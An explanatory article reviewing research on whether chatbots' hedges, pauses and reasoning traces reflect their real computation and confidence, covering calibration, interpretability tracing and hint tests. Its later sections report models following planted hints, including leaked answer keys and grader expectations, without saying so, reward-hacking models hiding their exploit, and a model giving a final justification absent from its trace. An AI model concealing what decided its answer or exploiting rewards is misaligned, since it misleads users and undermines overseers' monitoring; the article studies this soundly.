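# Whether AI Hedges, Pauses and Visible Reasoning Reflect Computation and Confidence

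## What hedges, pauses and visible reasoning could tell a reader

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are computer programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Their replies often include three things that would suggest thought in a person: a pause, written-out reasoning, and hedges, or words of doubt. Researchers have asked, mostly in experiments from 2025 and 2026, whether these signs reflect what the model computed and how much its answer should be trusted. The signs could also be a style the model learned in training, or something the interface adds.

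Suppose someone asks a chatbot what year a small museum in their town opened. For eight seconds the screen shows only the word "Thinking". Then a few lines of grey text scroll past, which mention two possible dates and a renovation and give the earlier date as the answer. The chatbot then replies, "I think it was 1961."

Most people would infer something from each of these signs. The wait suggests that the question was hard, and people do use response time to judge how sure another person is, according to Steyvers and Peters (2025) in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*. The grey text looks like a record of how the answer came about, and users tend to assume it is one, according to Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) in *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on how models reason. "I think" suggests an answer that is probably right and worth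 checking. All three inferences would be fair with a friend, whose hesitation, muttering and "I think" plausibly come from the same doubt. A chatbot's pause, grey text and "I think" come from more varied sources and may not agree with each other.

### How a model writes a reply

The model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), an introduction for non-specialists, gives a typical vocabulary size of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It repeats this until the model produces a special end token or the text reaches a maximum length.

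A language model turns incoming text into outgoing probabilities through a series of layers, from a dozen to more than a hundred. At each layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state, which typically contains between a thousand and ten thousand numbers. Each layer updates these lists with information from earlier tokens. Anything the model has computed about the museum so far, beyond the words already in the text, is in the hidden states.

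Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, works through a single step with a toy vocabulary of three words. After "The dog chased", the final hidden state yields a score of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". Raising *e* to each score and dividing by the sum of the results gives probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. The software then picks a word at random according to these probabilities, so "cat" is the most likely, but "ball" still comes up about one time in four. Because of this random choice, the same question asked twice can get different answers. A setting called temperature divides the scores before the probabilities are calculated. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "cat" rises to about 0.86, and at 2 it falls to about 0.50. (Krishnamurthy prints 0.90 and 0.46, but the formula gives these values.)

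In "I think it was 1961", the model generates "think" before the year. The hedge can therefore reflect doubt about 1961 only if the hidden states already carry some information about the coming answer and how uncertain it is, or if the answer already appears in earlier text.

Reasoning models usually produce such earlier text. Developers train them to write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before the answer, and the interface uses markers to identify where the trace starts and stops. The same loop produces the trace, one token at a time. Each token requires another run through the layers, so a longer trace means a longer wait, though busy servers and deliberate design can also lengthen a wait.

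A written trace can help a model reach an answer. The number of layers limits how many steps a model can take in one run, but later runs can use intermediate results that the model has written down. Pan and colleagues describe components inside models that retrieve the latest result for use in the next step. But they also review experiments in which models combined facts without writing anything down. To answer where a museum's architect grew up, for example, a model must first identify the architect. In experiments on such questions, early layers identified the linking fact and later layers used it. Models also seem to use several methods at once to reach an answer, such as recall, rules of thumb and step-by-step calculation. A line of prose can follow at most one of these, so even a useful trace is likely to be a partial account.

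### What training rewards

Training does little to make the trace an accurate account of how the model reached its answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the reward used to train a first version, R1-Zero. The reward gave equal weight to whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning stood between the required markers. A trace with a false step and a correct answer therefore received the same reward as a flawless one. During training the traces grew longer, and the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The extra text presumably helped the model reach correct answers, but it could do so without accurately describing how the model reached them.

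R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore began training the finished model, R1, on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, and added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. Performance fell slightly, but readability improved. So R1's traces resemble a person thinking aloud partly because its developers wanted readable text. Later in training, the helpfulness reward depended only on the final summary, while the safety reward also depended on the reasoning.

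Developers also tune models on ratings of whole replies, and tone affects those ratings. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested several reward models (programs that stand in for human raters) and found that all of them scored a blunt wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong one. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), training on an AI judge's ratings made an image-and-text model hedge more. Such tuning can change how often a model hedges without changing how reliable its answers are.

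Hedges, pauses and visible reasoning could still be informative under these training methods. A model may hedge more often where its answers are unstable, and its visible reasoning may follow its computation where a problem is too long to solve without written steps.

### Three separate questions

Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how closely what a model displays matches the internal process or state it appears to report. A faithful reasoning trace includes the factors that led to the answer, and a faithful "I think" appears when the model's answer is unsettled.

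Does the sign predict whether the answer is right? This compares the sign with the world and can ignore the model's insides altogether.

Does the reader take the sign correctly? A hedge that readers mistake for politeness tells them nothing, however well it fits the model.

A sign can be a good guide to one of these and a poor guide to another. Suppose the model always says, without a hedge, that the museum opened in 1961, when it actually opened in 1963. The confident tone matches the model's internal confidence, but the answer is wrong. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call such cases "honest mistakes" and argue that only more knowledge can fix them. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of how models monitor their own performance, also distinguish matching expressed doubt to internal doubt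 from matching confidence to accuracy, since a model that does the first will fail at the second whenever its internal doubt is a poor guide to its errors.

Hedges could also predict errors without reflecting the model's state on the particular question. Yona and colleagues worry that a model could learn to hedge whenever a question contains a rare name. Models do get questions about obscure museums wrong more often than questions about the Louvre, so these hedges would predict errors fairly well. But the model would hedge even if it had an obscure museum's date firmly stored.

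Steyvers and Peters warn that people without expertise in a subject may be especially swayed by surface features of a reply, such as its length or a lack of hedges. In such cases, the error may come entirely from how people interpret the reply.

To test whether the displayed text matches the computation, researchers need a way to observe the computation without relying on that text. One way is to use a probe, a small classifier trained to read a single piece of information from a model's hidden states. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) recorded the hidden states of two large reasoning models as they worked on multiple-choice questions, and trained probes to predict which option each model would finally pick. On easy recall questions, the probes could often predict the option well before the trace revealed it. On hard science questions, the text and the hidden states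 progressed more closely together. A probe shows only that information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to alter the hidden states and see what happens to the answer.

### Ten answers to one question

There is also a way to study a model's confidence from outside, which is to ask again. Intrinsic confidence is how consistently a model gives the same answer when someone puts the same question to it many times. Yona and colleagues define it for a particular answer A. Draw *k* fresh answers from the model, count how many contradict A, and compute

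confidence in A = 1 − (number of contradicting answers ÷ *k*)

Answers count as agreeing unless they contradict each other, even if they are worded differently. For example, "1961", "I think he was born in 1961" and "August 4, 1961" all agree on Barack Obama's year of birth.

For the museum, suppose ten samples give 1961 seven times, 1962 twice and 1959 once. Three answers contradict 1961, so the intrinsic confidence in 1961 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. This confidence is specific to each answer, so if the chatbot had shown the user 1962 instead, it would be 0.2.

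Ten samples give a rough estimate of how often a model's answers agree. If the long-run rate is 0.7, a batch of ten contains exactly seven agreeing answers only about 27% of the time, and six or fewer about 35% of the time. Agreement also depends on temperature. When it is near zero, the software nearly always picks the most likely token, so the ten answers will mostly agree even if other tokens were almost as likely.

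Yona and colleagues score a hedge by measuring the distance between the model's intrinsic confidence and the probability a reader would assign to the claim from the wording alone. With an intrinsic confidence of 70%, "I think it was 1961" is perfectly faithful if it reads as 70% sure, because the distance is zero. If a flat "It opened in 1961" reads as 95% sure, the distance is 0.25 and the score drops from 1 to 0.75. In practice, another language model estimates how sure the wording sounds, so the score depends partly on how that model interprets "I think". Results of this kind therefore deserve a little caution.

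### Calibration and discrimination

An intrinsic confidence of 0.7 means a 70% chance of being right only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy on average. Of the answers to which a calibrated model assigns 70% confidence, 70% are correct. Researchers usually check calibration by sorting answers into bins by confidence and comparing each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers.

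A model's confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for deciding which answers to check. Yona and colleagues imagine a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its right and wrong answers carry the same label, so it lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong answer, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

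Three invented models, each right on 60 of 100 questions, show how the two properties vary independently.

| Model | Confidence it states | Right answers | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on all 100 | 60 | Yes | 0.50 |
| B | 90% on 50, 30% on 50 | 45 and 15 | Yes | 0.81 |
| C | 99% on 60, 95% on 40 | 60 and 0 | No | 1.00 |

Model C is very overconfident, but a reader who learned how its stated confidence varies could pick out every error. Model A's confidence matches its accuracy on average but doesn't help a reader judge any single answer. The person asking about the museum has only one answer to judge, so they need "I think" to provide discrimination. If a chatbot opened every reply with those words, they would be no more help with a single answer than model A's confidence.

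When a model's confidence only moderately separates its correct answers from its wrong ones, filtering by confidence discards many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting errors to 5% by withholding the least confident answers also meant withholding 52% of the correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. Published results for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85, though several come from older models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini. Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may never separate their true answers from their false ones perfectly, but they acknowledge the opposing view that the hidden states contain the necessary information and better probes could extract it.

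## Mental addition, filler dots and altered traces: what reasoning text leaves out

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, can add 36 and 59 without writing any steps. When researchers asked how it had done so, it described the method children learn at school, but its internal computation had used a different method.

### Two routes to 95

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and traced which features led to its answer. A feature is a pattern of activity inside the model that tends to appear in one specific situation, such as when a number ends in 9. The researchers found two main paths running in parallel.

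One path estimated the rough size of the sum. Features for adding something near 57 fed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which fed into a feature for sums near 92. The other path worked out the last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 9 led to one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, much like an entry in a memorised table, and this led to a feature for sums ending in 5. It takes both paths to get the answer, 95, which is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

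In a separate conversation, the researchers asked Haiku for the sum in one word and then asked how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. But when they traced the 95 in this conversation, they found the same features as before. Haiku's explanation is partly right, since it did combine the 6 and the 9 to get a final 5. In the traced paths, though, the rough estimate takes the place of carrying.

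Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, gives a likely reason. Haiku may have learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people wrote, but it had to learn to do addition without such a guide and developed its own method.

Haiku wrote this explanation after the answer, so the explanation can't have helped produce it. A reasoning trace comes before the answer, and Anthropic describes two such cases. In one, Claude needed the square root of 0.64, and tracing showed features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64. In the other, Claude needed the cosine of a large number and sometimes wrote as if it had run a calculation, but tracing showed no sign of one.

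### What the tracing can establish

Lindsey and colleagues trace Haiku's computation through a replacement model, which approximates Haiku's internal activity using 30 million features that are easier to interpret. The approximation is incomplete, and it does not explain why Haiku moves information between particular tokens. A traced path is therefore a hypothesis about Haiku, which the researchers test by altering features in Haiku itself.

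One such test used academic citations. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 also becomes active when Haiku predicts the year of a journal article, if the volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal's founding ends in 9. For volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Haiku predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding a 9 and a 9, Haiku predicted 1998 instead. This is good evidence that Haiku uses these features to find last digits.

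It is much harder to show that a traced path is complete. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say even their successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They present the cases as proof that such mechanisms exist, without guaranteeing that they are common. The cosine result is also weaker evidence than the addition result, because the method could have missed a calculation elsewhere in the model.

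Interpreting a single prompt of a few dozen words also takes hours of human work, so researchers can't yet check long reasoning traces this way. Other experiments change the intermediate text and measure the effect on the answers.

### Dots in place of reasoning

One such change is to replace the written steps with a row of dots, which have no meaning. If the dots help a model as much as the steps do, the benefit doesn't depend on the words.

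Dots could help because later tokens can use the hidden states at each one, so a row of dots lets the model do more calculations in parallel. It does not allow a longer chain of dependent steps, because a dot does not record a result that the next pass through the layers can start from.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested this with a four-layer model of only 34 million parameters (its adjustable numbers). They trained it from scratch to say whether a list of digit strings contained three whose digits added up to a multiple of 10 in every position. For example, 10, 73 and 27 qualify because their first digits add up to 10 and so do their second digits. On lists of 12 strings, the longest in the comparison, the model was right 66% of the time when it answered immediately, which was close to guessing. With dots before the answer, it was right every time.

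This gain depended on unusual training. Half of the examples contained written steps that split the puzzle into independent pieces, which taught the model a method it could also carry out over dots. When Pfau and colleagues trained the model on dots alone, its accuracy stayed at about 71%, no better than when the model answered immediately. Training on written steps that each depended on the last didn't teach the model to use dots either. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler on common tests.

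Some much larger models now benefit without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, with a trillion. They placed dots, counting sequences or the alphabet between the question and the answer, and included five examples in the same format. The table gives accuracy without and with filler.

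| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall a fact and add a number to it | 54% → 72% | – |
| Recall two numerical facts and add them | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Identify a name and give one of its letters | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a system of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Filler helped Qwen 3 480B, another large model, only slightly on the letter task and not at all on addition. Scrambled sequences also helped less than orderly ones, so filler can hinder a model.

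Brauer and colleagues could read some of the unwritten work from the hidden states. When DeepSeek V3 added the atomic numbers of two elements, the first number was easiest to detect at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers were still present but the sum was missing, so it had recalled the numbers but failed to add them.

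To test whether the model used this information, the researchers took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. They copied what the model had stored at the dots for one question into its run on the other. With 100 dots, the first question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. What the model stored at the dots therefore affected its answer but was not the only source of it.

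### Traces from the wrong maze

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested traces that had a meaning, but the wrong one. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The training examples included a trace from A*, a standard search algorithm, before each path. A* repeatedly explores the square with the lowest total of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. Each entry in the trace records an operation on one square, so a program can check whether the whole trace is valid.

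The researchers also made a swapped version of the training data. It had the same mazes and correct paths, but each maze came with the trace from a different maze. They trained separate models on the two versions, and another on paths with no traces.

On mazes of the type used in training, the model trained only on paths solved 10.0%, and the model trained on correct traces solved 79.9%. The model trained on swapped traces solved 83.3%, although none of the traces it wrote before a correct path was valid. The gap between correct and swapped traces was larger in a second pair of models, trained on cave-like mazes with loops, where the model with correct traces solved 56.2% of such mazes and the model with swapped traces solved 89.1%.

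Rewarding correct answers didn't make the traces more reliable. Valmeekam and colleagues trained the cave-maze model further by rewarding correct paths, much as DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers. Accuracy on cave-like mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct paths with a fully valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

The benefit of swapped traces may come from their consistent form. When the researchers swapped only a small share of the traces, accuracy fell, but it recovered as the share approached 100%. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from the same group, similarly suggests that a consistent pattern in the training data may matter more than meaning. A model may instead learn to rely on traces that always match the maze and to ignore the content of traces that never do, but do badly when the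 two kinds are mixed and hard to tell apart. If it ignores the content of irrelevant traces, it might still use them much as other models use dots.

These experiments do not show that a model trained on correct traces ignores what it writes. To show that, researchers would have to change its traces while it was solving a maze. The models were tiny by current standards and learned only one task, but the group reports broadly similar results from fine-tuning Qwen3 8B, a general-purpose language model, on the mazes. Results on ordinary questions were less clear. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), the group fine-tuned two models with between one and two billion parameters on three sets of questions. Incorrect traces gave the best answers on one set, correct traces on another, and fine-tuning without traces on the third.

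Valmeekam and colleagues themselves conclude only that intermediate text need not have a meaning that people can interpret. They accept that it sometimes could.

### Text as working memory

A trace can be useful even if it is not a transcript of the computation. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the analogy of solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing your memory every ten seconds. Before each reset, you can read the board and add one word. You would probably write down intermediate results and leave out the mental arithmetic that produced them. You couldn't solve the problem without the board, but someone who read it afterwards would learn only part of how you solved it.

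They also give a mathematical example, the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number after the first depends on all the earlier ones:

42 = (1 × 14) + (1 × 5) + (2 × 2) + (5 × 1) + (14 × 1)

A program that calculates 42 this way needs the earlier numbers, but the list contains none of the multiplications. Levy and colleagues then imagine a program that adds ten to each number when it writes the number down and subtracts ten when it reads the number back. Its notes would be 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24. The program could use these notes just as well, but they would mislead anyone else.

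The second program shows that text could have a private meaning for a model, but not that reasoning traces usually do. Levy and colleagues think real models probably use more intricate codes. In at least one case, however, the text's ordinary meaning was a good guide to the model's computation. When DeepSeek V3 solved systems of equations in a fixed written format, Brauer and colleagues found each value in the hidden states just before the model wrote it. Pan and colleagues also describe research on Llama 2, an older model, that found individual neurons holding partial results, such as carried digits, during written arithmetic. A model can therefore carry digits as part of its computation, though Haiku apparently didn't when it added 36 and 59.

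Levy and colleagues argue that only text carries information from one token to the next. The experiments with dots are consistent with this. Later tokens used numbers stored in the hidden states at the dots, but the model could recompute those states from the question and the dots. A person who reads the full text therefore has all the information the model started from, but can't see most of the computation the model did with it.

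If a problem needs more sequential steps than the model's layers can perform in one pass, the model has to write some intermediate results into the text, in whatever form it can use. Pfau and colleagues point out that filler dots can't replace those results.

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, recommends treating a trace as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning. This seems sensible. If a chatbot's trace mentions two possible opening dates for a museum, a user can look up both, even if the trace doesn't show how the model chose between them.

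### Which steps change the answer

A reader might still hope to find the steps that mattered most. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured a step's importance by restarting the model many times from just before the step and just after it. They then compared how often it reached its original answer:

importance = share reaching that answer after the step − share reaching it before

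They ran 50 continuations from each point. In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar remarks about a possible mistake. The first, about the problem's setup, made no difference. The second, about the coordinates of a point, led the model to find a sign error and raised the share from about 52% to about 94%.

Du and colleagues counted a step as a turning point if they were at least 95% confident that it changed the share by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 1.8% of steps qualified in mathematics solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, with its extended reasoning turned off.

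They then asked other language models to pick out these steps from the text. These judges ranked the steps by importance and scored higher when the consequential ones were nearer the top. A random ranking would score about 0.02, and even an ideal judge would score only about 0.5 to 0.6 because of random variation in the measurements. Without special training, the best judge scored about a ninth of that ceiling on problems like those in the main dataset. After training on the task, judges reached 0.28 to 0.30 for solutions with wrong answers, but only 0.065 to 0.10 for solutions with correct ones. The wrong solutions may have been easier partly because their consequential step was often the one that stated the final answer.

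A step can score zero even if the model needs it. Suppose a model is evaluating a long logical expression and would work out the same intermediate value every time it restarted. Writing that value down would not change its chance of reaching the answer, although a wrong value might well have led to a wrong answer. The measure therefore finds steps that change the chance of reaching the answer, but it can miss routine intermediate results that the model relies on. The study also used language models as judges, so it does not show how well people would do.

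### Looking for unfaithful traces in hidden states

Hidden states might help detect unfaithful reasoning if the wording is a poor guide. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces VERITAS, a detector that follows hidden states across layers and through five stages of a trace. VERITAS translates these states into words that the states make the model more likely to produce. A simple classifier then uses patterns in the words to label the trace as faithful or unfaithful.

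Wang and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the detector's accuracies on faithful and unfaithful traces. Guessing would score 0.5. Across five datasets, VERITAS averaged 0.749 with hidden states from Qwen3-4B and 0.737 with those from Llama 3.1 8B. The best alternatives averaged 0.655 and 0.644, while language models that judged the text directly averaged about 0.58 and 0.50.

This is a clear improvement, but a detector with this accuracy would still raise many false alarms if unfaithful traces were uncommon. If 100 of 1,000 traces were unfaithful and the detector classified 75% of each kind correctly, it would flag 75 unfaithful traces and 225 faithful ones.

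The labels were also indirect. In four datasets, experts judged whether each trace was faithful, and in the fifth, the label depended on whether the trace acknowledged a misleading hint that the model had followed.

The hidden states generally came from a different model than the one that wrote the trace. The researchers fed finished traces, many of them from models such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, into Qwen or Llama and recorded the hidden states as that model read them. VERITAS therefore mostly detects differences in how a second model processes the text, and does not observe the computation that produced it. The second model received only the question and the trace, so the clues must have been in the text, even though the language models that judged it directly mostly failed to use them.

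## Hidden hints: whether the reasoning names what decided the answer

Researchers rarely know what decided a model's answer, so they can't tell whether the reasoning trace left it out. With misleading hints, like those in one of the VERITAS datasets, they plant the deciding factor themselves and only have to check whether it appears in the trace.

### How the test works

Suppose a multiple-choice question asks when a museum opened, and the model picks B, 1961. Researchers ask again, changing only one thing: they add a line saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, 1962. The model now picks C, probably because of the added line. If its visible reasoning discusses a renovation and concludes 1962 without mentioning the professor, that reasoning probably leaves out what decided the answer.

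Now suppose the researchers do this with 200 questions. The answer switches to the hinted option on 60 of them, and 15 of those 60 traces mention the hint:

acknowledgement rate = 15 ÷ 60 = 25%

The other 140 questions don't count, because the hint had no visible effect for the trace to report.

The hint may not have caused all 60 switches, since a model asked the same question twice sometimes changes its answer. If 30 of the 200 answers would have changed without a hint, and those changes were spread evenly across the three other options, about 10 would have switched to the hinted option by chance. A trace that leaves out the hint in those 10 cases is accurate. If none of the 10 mentions it, the corrected rate of mentioning the hint is 15 ÷ 50, or 30%.

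Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They suggested a wrong answer in the prompt or reordered the options, and the models' answers changed while their explanations didn't mention the cause. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning itself. As Mehta (2026) recounts in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, they inserted mistakes, rephrased the text or replaced it with filler, and checked whether the answer changed. Their tests show whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, while a hint test shows whether that reasoning mentions a particular cause of the answer.

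Anthropic applied hint tests to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. Training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates modestly, but the improvement then levelled off. Models trained to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

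### Twelve open-weight models

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters are public. Each model answered 498 questions, 300 from a broad set of exam subjects and 198 from graduate-level science, first without a hint and then with each of six hints. The hints always pointed to a wrong option. One hint only listed that option first, so there was no added text to mention in the trace, and it changed few answers. The other five changed the answer to the hinted option in 10,276 runs, about a third of the runs that included them.

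Two methods then sorted the traces. In the first, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each trace relied on the hint to reach its answer. The second method searched for telltale phrases, such as a reference to what the professor believes, and sent only the traces without such phrases to a panel of three other models. The table gives the share of traces each method counted as acknowledging the hint.

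| Hint | Switched answers | Sonnet judge | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags around the question contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
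| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The traces mentioned the professor and the model's own earlier answer least often, by the Sonnet judge's count. These hints are also the closest to ordinary conversation, where people often mention what they have heard or return to something the chatbot told them before, but rarely paste in a stolen answer key.

The models differed a great deal in how often they acknowledged the hint. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash did so in 39.7% of cases, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9%. Size was a poor predictor, since QwQ and OLMo 3.1 both have 32 billion parameters but acknowledged the hint in 56.3% and 81.0% of cases.

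DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice the 39% in Anthropic's. Young gives three likely reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the hosted version of R1 may have changed, and the judge may have used a looser standard for what counts as an acknowledgement. Comparing Anthropic's 25% for Claude with Young's 69.7% therefore doesn't show that open-weight models are more likely to acknowledge hints.

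### What counts as a mention

The two methods in the table give the most different results for the professor hint. If a trace begins, "The professor thinks it's C, but let me work it out," and then reasons to C, a phrase search counts it as acknowledging the hint. A judge looking for reliance on the hint may not count it, because the text presents the answer as the result of independent work.

In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), the phrase search and panel accepted 883 professor-hint traces that the Sonnet judge rejected, while the judge accepted only two that the search and panel rejected. The two methods agreed on 56.5% of all the professor-hint traces. Given how often each one accepted a trace, they would have agreed on about 54% by chance.

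The choice of method also changed which models ranked highest. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 under the phrase search and panel (98.9%) but seventh under the Sonnet judge (68.3%). OLMo 3.1 moved from ninth to third.

Young does not claim that either automated method is correct, and compared them with each other rather than with human labels. Any mention of the professor is enough to show a reader that the model had received outside advice, but a reader who wants to know why the model chose C needs the stricter standard. Under both methods, between about 17% and 30% of traces left out the hint.

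### What reaches the answer

The counts so far cover the reasoning trace, but many people read only the answer below it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) checked the trace and the answer separately for mentions of the hint, in 10,506 cases where the same 12 models had followed one. It searched for simple keywords, such as "professor" or "expert" for the professor hint.

| Where a keyword appeared | Cases | Share |
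|---|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

Overall, a keyword appeared in 87.8% of the traces but only 32.8% of the answers. When the answer had no keyword, the trace still had one 82% of the time. A reader who saw only the answer would have missed most of the signs that the model had followed a hint.

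The gap varied widely between models. For Step-3.5-Flash, 94.7% of cases had a keyword only in the trace, compared with 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. In 819 cases, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B never included a keyword in its answer, although 93% of its traces had one.

These figures probably overstate how much the models left out of their explanations, partly because many of the answers had no explanation that could have mentioned the hint. In the models with the widest gaps, the most common pattern was a long trace followed by a single letter. Such a reply omits the reasons for the answer but doesn't give the user false ones.

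The keywords also include everyday words. For the hint about an earlier answer, "consistent" counted as an acknowledgement, but a trace of several thousand tokens could easily contain that word for other reasons. Keywords appeared in roughly 83% of cases with this hint, while the Sonnet judge classified only 35.5% of the traces as relying on it. Keyword matching seems to have overcounted here, although Young treats it as conservative because it misses paraphrases.

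Some individual cases are harder to dismiss. In a question about diabetic patients with catheters, DeepSeek-R1 noted in its trace that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported option B. The hint pointed to D. In its answer, R1 argued for D because these patients produce more dilute urine, an argument it never made in the trace. A user who saw only the answer would have taken this for the model's reason.

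Young suggests that training on the final answer alone may teach models to write polished replies that omit how they got there. R1 fits this hypothesis poorly. It had the second-smallest gap of the 12 models, even though DeepSeek based its helpfulness reward on the final summary alone.

Young tested no commercial models such as Claude or Gemini, whose developers process the reasoning to varying degrees before anyone outside sees it.

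### Incomplete or unfaithful

Any explanation leaves things out, so a trace that doesn't mention the hint may only be incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) make this objection in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* and test it on three small models with three to eight billion parameters. At least 80% of the traces were unfaithful by the usual hint test.

They then ran other tests on the same traces. In one, they replaced the whole trace with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. It changed for more than 20% of the traces in many settings, and for 60% in one. In another test, they trained the model to forget single steps of its reasoning. For the smallest model, forgetting a step changed the answer in at least half of the cases they could test. So the traces often affected the answer even though they left out the hint.

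Their causal analysis supports this, since part of the hint's effect on the answer passed through traces that never mentioned the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to write an argument for 1962, which might then lead it to choose 1962. Such a trace helps produce the answer, but it leaves out the professor's opinion, which a user would want to know about when deciding whether to trust 1962.

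Zaman and Srivastava also argue that models would mention hints more often if they had more chances. They drew many traces for each question and estimated the probability that at least one would mention the hint. For the professor hint, the probability with 16 traces was nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B but below 50% for the other two models. Extra traces made little difference for hints in metadata or in a visual pattern.

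The 90% is less impressive than it sounds. If a model mentioned the hint in just 13% of its traces, the chance of at least one mention in 16 independent attempts would be

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

The result does show that Gemma can mention the professor in its reasoning. But a user normally sees one trace, so the rate for a single trace matters to them.

### Hints that take some working out

A hint such as "The answer is C" is so simple that a model can use it without writing anything down. METR argues that tests with such hints therefore reveal little about reasoning that a model has to do in writing. Its researchers built a harder test from math problems with whole-number answers, which made lucky guesses unlikely. They kept only problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts without help, and wrote 131 hints of varying difficulty. One easy hint was a grading program that contained the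 answer. A harder one was an email exchange that required the model to solve a puzzle about a donkey eating pasta and then add 4.

METR's main measure was more lenient than the usual one. A trace passed if it either mentioned the clue or showed every major step of working it out. A trace that did the clue's arithmetic but attributed the numbers to a dream would pass, because a reader could still follow the calculation. Among 21,272 traces in which the model needed written reasoning to use the clue, METR found only three that plausibly failed. However, the models did not reliably mention the clue, even when it was complex.

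METR also tested whether the use of a clue could be detected from a trace that didn't mention the clue. It gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue, and asked it to judge whether the model had used one. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the traces in which the model had used a clue and 96.2% of those in which it hadn't. It was about as good at detecting the use of the easiest clues, which the traces often didn't mention.

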